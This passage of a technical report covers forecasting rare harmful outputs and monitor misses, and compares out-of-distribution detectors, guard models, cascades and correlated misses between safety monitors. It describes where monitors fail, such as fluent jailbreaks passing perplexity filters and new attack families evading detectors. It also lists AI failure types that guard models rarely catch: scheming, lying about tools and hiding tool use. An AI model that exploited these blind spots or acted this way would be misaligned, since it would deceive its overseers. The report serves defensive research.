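The forecast can change a good deal if the line bends in the tail. With the worked line's slope of −4, the worst prompt in a million would have a 44% chance of a harmful response. If the slope changed beyond one prompt in a thousand, that chance would be 14% with a slope of −8 and 86% with a slope of −2. The test of 1,000 prompts would look much the same in all three cases.

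The second assumption can fail even when the tail of the tested prompts is straight. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and is likely to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. A million tests have about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

Suppose the million tests give the line log S = −10s − 35. The worst prompt among them has about a 0.02% chance of producing a harmful response, and the forecast for the worst of ten billion is about 4%. If the kind of prompt missing from the tests leads to a harmful response 90% of the time, the deployment will produce about 90 harmful responses from it. The test scores would be the same whether or not this kind of prompt existed, so fitting a more flexible curve to them wouldn't help.

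Test traffic and live traffic can be similar overall and still differ greatly in their highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by common measures of average difference while their highest scores are arbitrarily far apart. A limit on how much the tails differ would help. If live prompts were at most ten times as likely as test prompts to exceed any high score, developers could allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. On the first worked line, that raises the forecast for a million prompts from 44% to 63%. But developers would need a reason to believe the factor of ten, which is hard to find when attackers choose the prompts.

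### Noise, curvature and missing prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts. One part is noise, which is present even if the tail is exactly straight and the test set lacks nothing. The method assumes that exactly 1 prompt in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 scores. That score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater on average than the method assumes, which tends to make forecasts too high. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test set, the average forecast equals the highest score to expect from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment has.

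The noise is also large. For a deployment about 20 times the size of the test set, the typical error is as big as the one caused by getting the number of deployment prompts wrong by a factor of 25. On the first worked line, an error of that size would turn a forecast of 44% into about 16% or 69%. Changing how the method assigns shares to the top scores can remove the average bias, but most of the noise remains.

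The other parts depend on the model. Curvature can make the forecast too low if the tail rises faster than the line, or too high if the tail levels off. Missing a kind of high-scoring prompt can only make the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Every model's worst case was higher than forecast. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was 5 to 246 times too low, depending on the model, with no consistent trend by model size. These factors come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast was least accurate, so they overstate the usual error. They also concern only the first token of a response, which may be a poor guide to how harmful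 the rest is.

Results differed for other scores from WildChat prompts. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four out of five scores, including response length and a measure of toxicity. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some of these scores approach a ceiling that the line doesn't account for. For a version of the offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, although the deployment was ten times the size of the test set in both cases. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecasts will err in the safe direction.

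### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Without constraints, this training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one experiment, the model had a secret password and users tried to extract it. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score.

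With that safeguard and a fresh split at every step, training reduced the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. The typical forecast had been wrong by a factor of nearly 60 and was now wrong by a factor of less than 2. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, however, forecast training and ordinary reward training reduced the error by similar factors, 14 and 15. A further correction to the forecasts raised these factors to 52 for forecast training and 26 for reward training.

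The password result has limited practical use because the highest leak probability also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. No deployment would see a leak that unlikely, however wrong the forecast. A version of the method that tries to change the model as little as possible left the risks high enough for forecasts to matter. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for a stricter password game and 3.2 for the toxic WildChat prompts. A factor of 3.2 means that the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by a little under half.

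Training against a score can also make the score unreliable. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on WildChat, forecasts improved greatly, but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. They don't count those runs as evidence, and the models from the gentler version of the training answered normally. They also checked that a model trained on the password game had not merely moved its leaks past the first token, where the score is measured. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled responses, and the trained one in none.

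The training sets contained the same rare kinds of prompt as the final tests. Training still helped about as much when the researchers drew test sets from only the mildest attacks and deployments from the others, but it used samples of those other attacks. This training lets developers make accurate forecasts from small test sets once they have collected large sets that include the dangerous kinds of prompt.

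### Forecasting a monitor's misses

These experiments forecast failures by a model, but developers could apply the same method to a monitor. For each staged attack, let g be the threshold minus the monitor's score before the sigmoid. It is negative if the monitor catches the attack and positive if it misses. (Scores after the sigmoid bunch up near 0 and 1, which would bend the tail.)

Suppose a monitor catches all 1,000 attacks in a test, and the line through the ten narrowest catches is log S = −3g − 12. A miss requires g above 0, and at g = 0 the line gives S = e⁻¹², or about one attack in 163,000. The rule for tests without a miss supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 0.3%, or one in 333. The much lower estimate from the line depends on assuming that it stays straight between one in 1,000 and one in 163,000, where there is no data. The line may be more useful as a warning.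 If the narrowest catches are only just above the threshold, the monitor will probably miss some attacks soon, even though its measured recall is 100%.

The forecast applies to future attacks drawn from the same mixture as the staged ones, so we can infer little from it about an attacker who keeps sending one prompt that works. A new family of attacks can make the forecast wrong in the same way as the missing prompt type. For example, no one could have predicted from the jailbreak detector MTK's scores on eleven families of attack that it would miss nearly every SAA attack on Llama-3.

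Developers could instead forecast harm that gets past the monitor by defining p as the probability that a response is harmful and raises no alarm. This would test the model and the monitor together, but it needs a separate judge that can recognise harm the monitor misses. If the monitor itself decided which responses were harmful, p would be zero for every prompt.

The method can forecast false alarms from ordinary traffic alone. The quantile rule needs at least 99,999 benign examples to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A line fitted through the highest scores of 10,000 benign examples could suggest a provisional threshold, but without the rule's guarantee. Neither approach gives any information about recall.

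Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment. The highest p so far would show how close the model has come to misbehaving, and the line would estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Regular updates should help when traffic changes gradually. But a new kind of attack would affect the forecast only after it had received a high score, and if the attack evaded the monitor that assigns the scores, the forecast would not change.

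## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and stronger classifiers as a second check

An attack that gets a low score from a monitor does not trigger the monitor's alarm, and any forecast based on its scores will miss the attack too. A second system might still catch it, such as a detector that flags inputs unlike the ordinary data, whether or not they look harmful, or a stronger classifier that judges the same input again.

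### Mahalanobis distance and perplexity

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations, **x**, lie from the ordinary average, **μ**, allowing for how much ordinary activations vary:

distance = √[(**x** − **μ**)' C⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

Here C is the covariance matrix of the activations on ordinary inputs. For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations have mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The input (2, 0) then has a distance of 2, while (0, 1) has a distance of 100, even though (0, 1) is closer to the mean in straight-line distance. The earlier linear example used these same activations, and the squared distance of (0, 1), 10,000, is the multiplier in the bound on the error for that input. Good performance on ordinary inputs therefore guarantees little about performance on an input with a large distance.

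Mahalanobis distance, which allows for variation in the data, separated toxic texts from safe ones better than plain distance did in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). On 2,000 toxic and 10,000 safe texts, its AUROC was 0.944, compared with 0.733 for plain distance.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2. If five of them had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would rise only to 2.7, while a hundred tokens at 0.3 would give 3.3. Perplexity is therefore better at catching text that is slightly odd throughout than at catching text with one very odd phrase.

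### Adding a detector to a guard model

A ready-made classifier is hard to test on unforeseen failures, because its developers may have trained it on every failure that researchers know about. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models, which are text classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training set of about 85,000 conversations and tested the models on those seven.

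They combined the two scores by adding λ times the unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score. They made λ as large as they could without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
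| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
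| *Average of all eight rows* | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The detectors raised average recall by about seven points, mostly by catching more of the kinds of failure that the guard model already partly caught. Three kinds of failure still went almost entirely undetected. Perplexity is poor at detecting lies about tools because only a few tokens in the conversation are unusual.

The gain also varied with the model and the false-positive limit. With both detectors, a Qwen guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model 20 times its size without them. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model gained only 0.4 points. On the 9B model, the gain was under two points when the false-positive rate was capped at 0.5%.

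More varied training data could not replace a detector. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven new failures and tested them on the one left out. With the smallest Gemma model, this raised recall on scheming to 70%, but recall on insecure code was still only 0.3%.

The 1% budget applies only to familiar traffic. When the team translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none, but the version with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

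### Learning only what safe use looks like

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ganguly and colleagues presented T3, a detector that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding. For each embedding, T3 computes four statistics about its neighbours, such as whether the embedding falls within the usual spacing between safe prompts. T3 fits a distribution to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, then flags any prompt whose numbers are improbable under that distribution.

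Ganguly and colleagues report how many safe prompts T3 flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The ranges below cover two versions of T3:

| Harmful test set | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0–2.5% |
| AdvBench | 15.8–17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4–53.6% |
| HarmBench | 58.5–67.0% |
| XSTest | 81.4–87.6% |

On OffensEval, T3 far outperformed the specialised safety classifiers it was compared with, the best of which flagged about half of the safe prompts. But T3's safe prompts come from collections of instructions and chat, so offensive tweets differ from them in form as well as content. HarmBench's requests look more like ordinary instructions, and T3 would flag most safe prompts on that benchmark. Setting the threshold for 95% recall also requires harmful examples, so a developer with only safe prompts could not do it.

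T3 also detected toxic text in 14 languages after training only on English. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to a signature of harm that languages share. But they say the safe examples in every test came from their own safe corpus, so a detector that only flagged foreign languages could also have done well on most of the tests. The Swahili result shows that this can happen.

### Disagreement without labels

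Another approach looks for inputs on which several plausible versions of a model disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of possible outputs instead of a single one. Their method, D3M, then

1. draws many sets of predictions for a batch of inputs
2. finds the set that disagrees most often with the classifier's average prediction
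3. raises an alarm if that disagreement rate is unusually high compared with batches of familiar inputs.

D3M needs no labels from deployment. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected a drop in accuracy on tissue images from new hospitals 89% of the time with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. On heart-disease records, it detected the drop 69% of the time with batches of 50, but the standard deviation across runs was 33 percentage points. It rarely raised an alarm when hospital records had changed over time but the classifier's accuracy had barely fallen, an advantage over detectors that react to any change.

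D3M is better suited to detecting a gradual decline than a single attack. One strange input in a batch of 50 can change the disagreement rate by at most two percentage points. If one request in a million is dangerous, almost every batch will contain no dangerous requests.

Disagreement between versions is also useful only if they make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues combined five guard models by taking the highest of their scores, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single model. The five models' outputs were too correlated for combining them to add much.

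### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case an alarm only makes the system less useful. In one example, an image classifier was still right more than 80% of the time after the researchers visibly altered the brightness of its images. A model may also make a mistake on a familiar input, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss. After testing six monitors in 54 settings, they conclude that good results at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. They want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is easy for image classifiers because labelled errors are plentiful, but developers lack such labels for dangerous requests.

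Dangerous inputs can look familiar to a detector even when their activations contain a clear signal. Suppose a model has 1,024 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector measures squared Mahalanobis distance. This distance averages 1,024 on ordinary inputs, and a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 1,132. If an attack shifts one activation by five standard deviations, the average squared distance rises only to 1,049, and the detector catches about 4% of such attacks. A probe that read only that activation would catch over 99% at the same false-positive rate. The distance sums variation across all activations, so normal variation in the other 1,023 hides the shift.

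Feng and colleagues found a related problem in their guard models. The activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and those for the flattering and controlling responses fell near the same line. The researchers suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training.

Attackers can also make their text look ordinary. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocks improbable text, with its threshold set to block 1% of general instructions. It stopped every attack that used an odd-looking suffix but none written in fluent sentences.

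Like the fitted scores discussed earlier, a detector trained only on ordinary data cannot guarantee any recall without an assumption about what dangerous inputs look like, because it might accept every attack. Ganguly and colleagues assume that harmful prompts must depart from typical language. Their results support this assumption well for toxic posts but poorly for HarmBench.

Adding 20 examples fixed most of the Swahili problem, which is a good reply to the objection that these detectors raise false alarms. But someone has to confirm that the new examples are harmless, and each one widens the range of inputs the detector accepts. An attacker could exploit that widening, as Axelsson described for intrusion detectors.

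They can also reply that the two kinds of monitor catch different errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares monitors for a camera-based system that helps aircraft land. On normal images, a monitor designed to predict the system's errors improved safety about as much as the others did, with much less disruption. On corrupted images it was less effective, while the detector of unfamiliar inputs did well. All the monitors together rejected about half of the sources of error, but false alarms made the system noticeably less available.

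### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens every input and a more expensive one judges only some of them. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the request passes
- if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, a prompted language model decides
- if it is at or above τ₂, the monitor raises an alarm.

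When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either system alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything had a lower error than Flash. Beyond the best deferral rate, sending more cases to Flash raised the error, so the probe was evidently better than Flash on some of the cases where it was confident.

Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues also found the best deferral rate by sweeping over thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. Because their error measure weights false alarms much more heavily than missed attacks, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean the cascade catches more attacks.

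A cascade cannot correct a miss when the probe is confident, because it does not pass the request on to the language model. Suppose the probe scores 600 of 1,000 dangerous requests above τ₂, 250 between the thresholds and 150 below τ₁. If the language model catches 80% of the requests it receives, the cascade catches 800. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 850. In the drift experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, most of the classifier's errors were confident, so a cascade would not pass them on. Nor would it pass on a long-context attack if the probe scored the attack as low as the harmless code around it.

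Developers can lower τ₁ and drop τ₂, so that every request scoring above τ₁ goes to the language model. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 caught about a third of dangerous requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. A threshold that forwards 8% of ordinary traffic would send the language model about 69% of dangerous requests. This gain disappears if a new kind of attack scores no higher than ordinary traffic.

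Randomly checking low-scoring requests works poorly when attacks are very rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 10 million daily requests were dangerous. If the probe missed all 10, checking a random 1% of the traffic would add about 100,000 checks a day and include a dangerous request only once every ten days on average.

A better use of the extra checks might be to forward unfamiliar requests even when the probe's score is low. A false alarm from the unfamiliarity detector would then lead to some extra computation instead of a refusal, so harmless requests in Swahili would be much less of a problem. This would help only with attacks that look unfamiliar, and the cascade experiments on Gemini did not test this approach.

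### When two monitors miss the same inputs

If cost is no obstacle, both monitors can screen every input, and either can raise the alarm. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous inputs. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same inputs, the second monitor adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

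share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

With two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured such correlations on 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. Two models shared an error when both accepted the same false statement. The average correlation was 0.28 between probes on different models and 0.25 between the models' text answers. Two safety monitors with correlations like these would both miss about 3.5% or 3.3% of dangerous inputs, respectively. However, the statements were not dangerous inputs, and the paper compared probes with probes and text answers with text answers, so the results do not show how far a probe's errors overlap with a text classifier's.

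Choosing models from different families lowered the probes' correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it barely changed the share of false statements that both accepted. Under the formula, if two monitors each miss 10%, that drop in correlation would reduce their joint miss rate only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one monitor's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.9%. A more accurate second monitor can therefore help more than one from a different model family.

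Two monitors that work in unrelated ways can still miss the same inputs if some inputs are hard for both. Suppose that 90% of dangerous inputs are of familiar kinds and 10% are of new kinds. Within each group, the monitors miss inputs independently, and each misses 2% of the familiar kinds and 82% of the new ones. Each monitor then misses 10% of dangerous inputs overall, and both miss 6.8%, nearly all of them of new kinds.

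Alotaibi and Ahmed saw this effect in seven safeguards around a small, older language model. How easily each harmful request succeeded with no safeguard accounted for 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding pairs with the strongest one, a guard model. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% predicted from testing each one separately. The guard model alone let through 3%, but 19% under another style of attack.

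Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without labels. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that one number is less than another and that it is greater. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. It is also hard to apply to harmful requests, because a request has no obvious opposite that must be harmless.

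Developers can measure the correlation between two monitors' misses directly on staged attacks, but they need a large test because the monitors rarely both miss the same attack. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss, on average, 3 of 300 independent attacks if their errors were independent, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.28.
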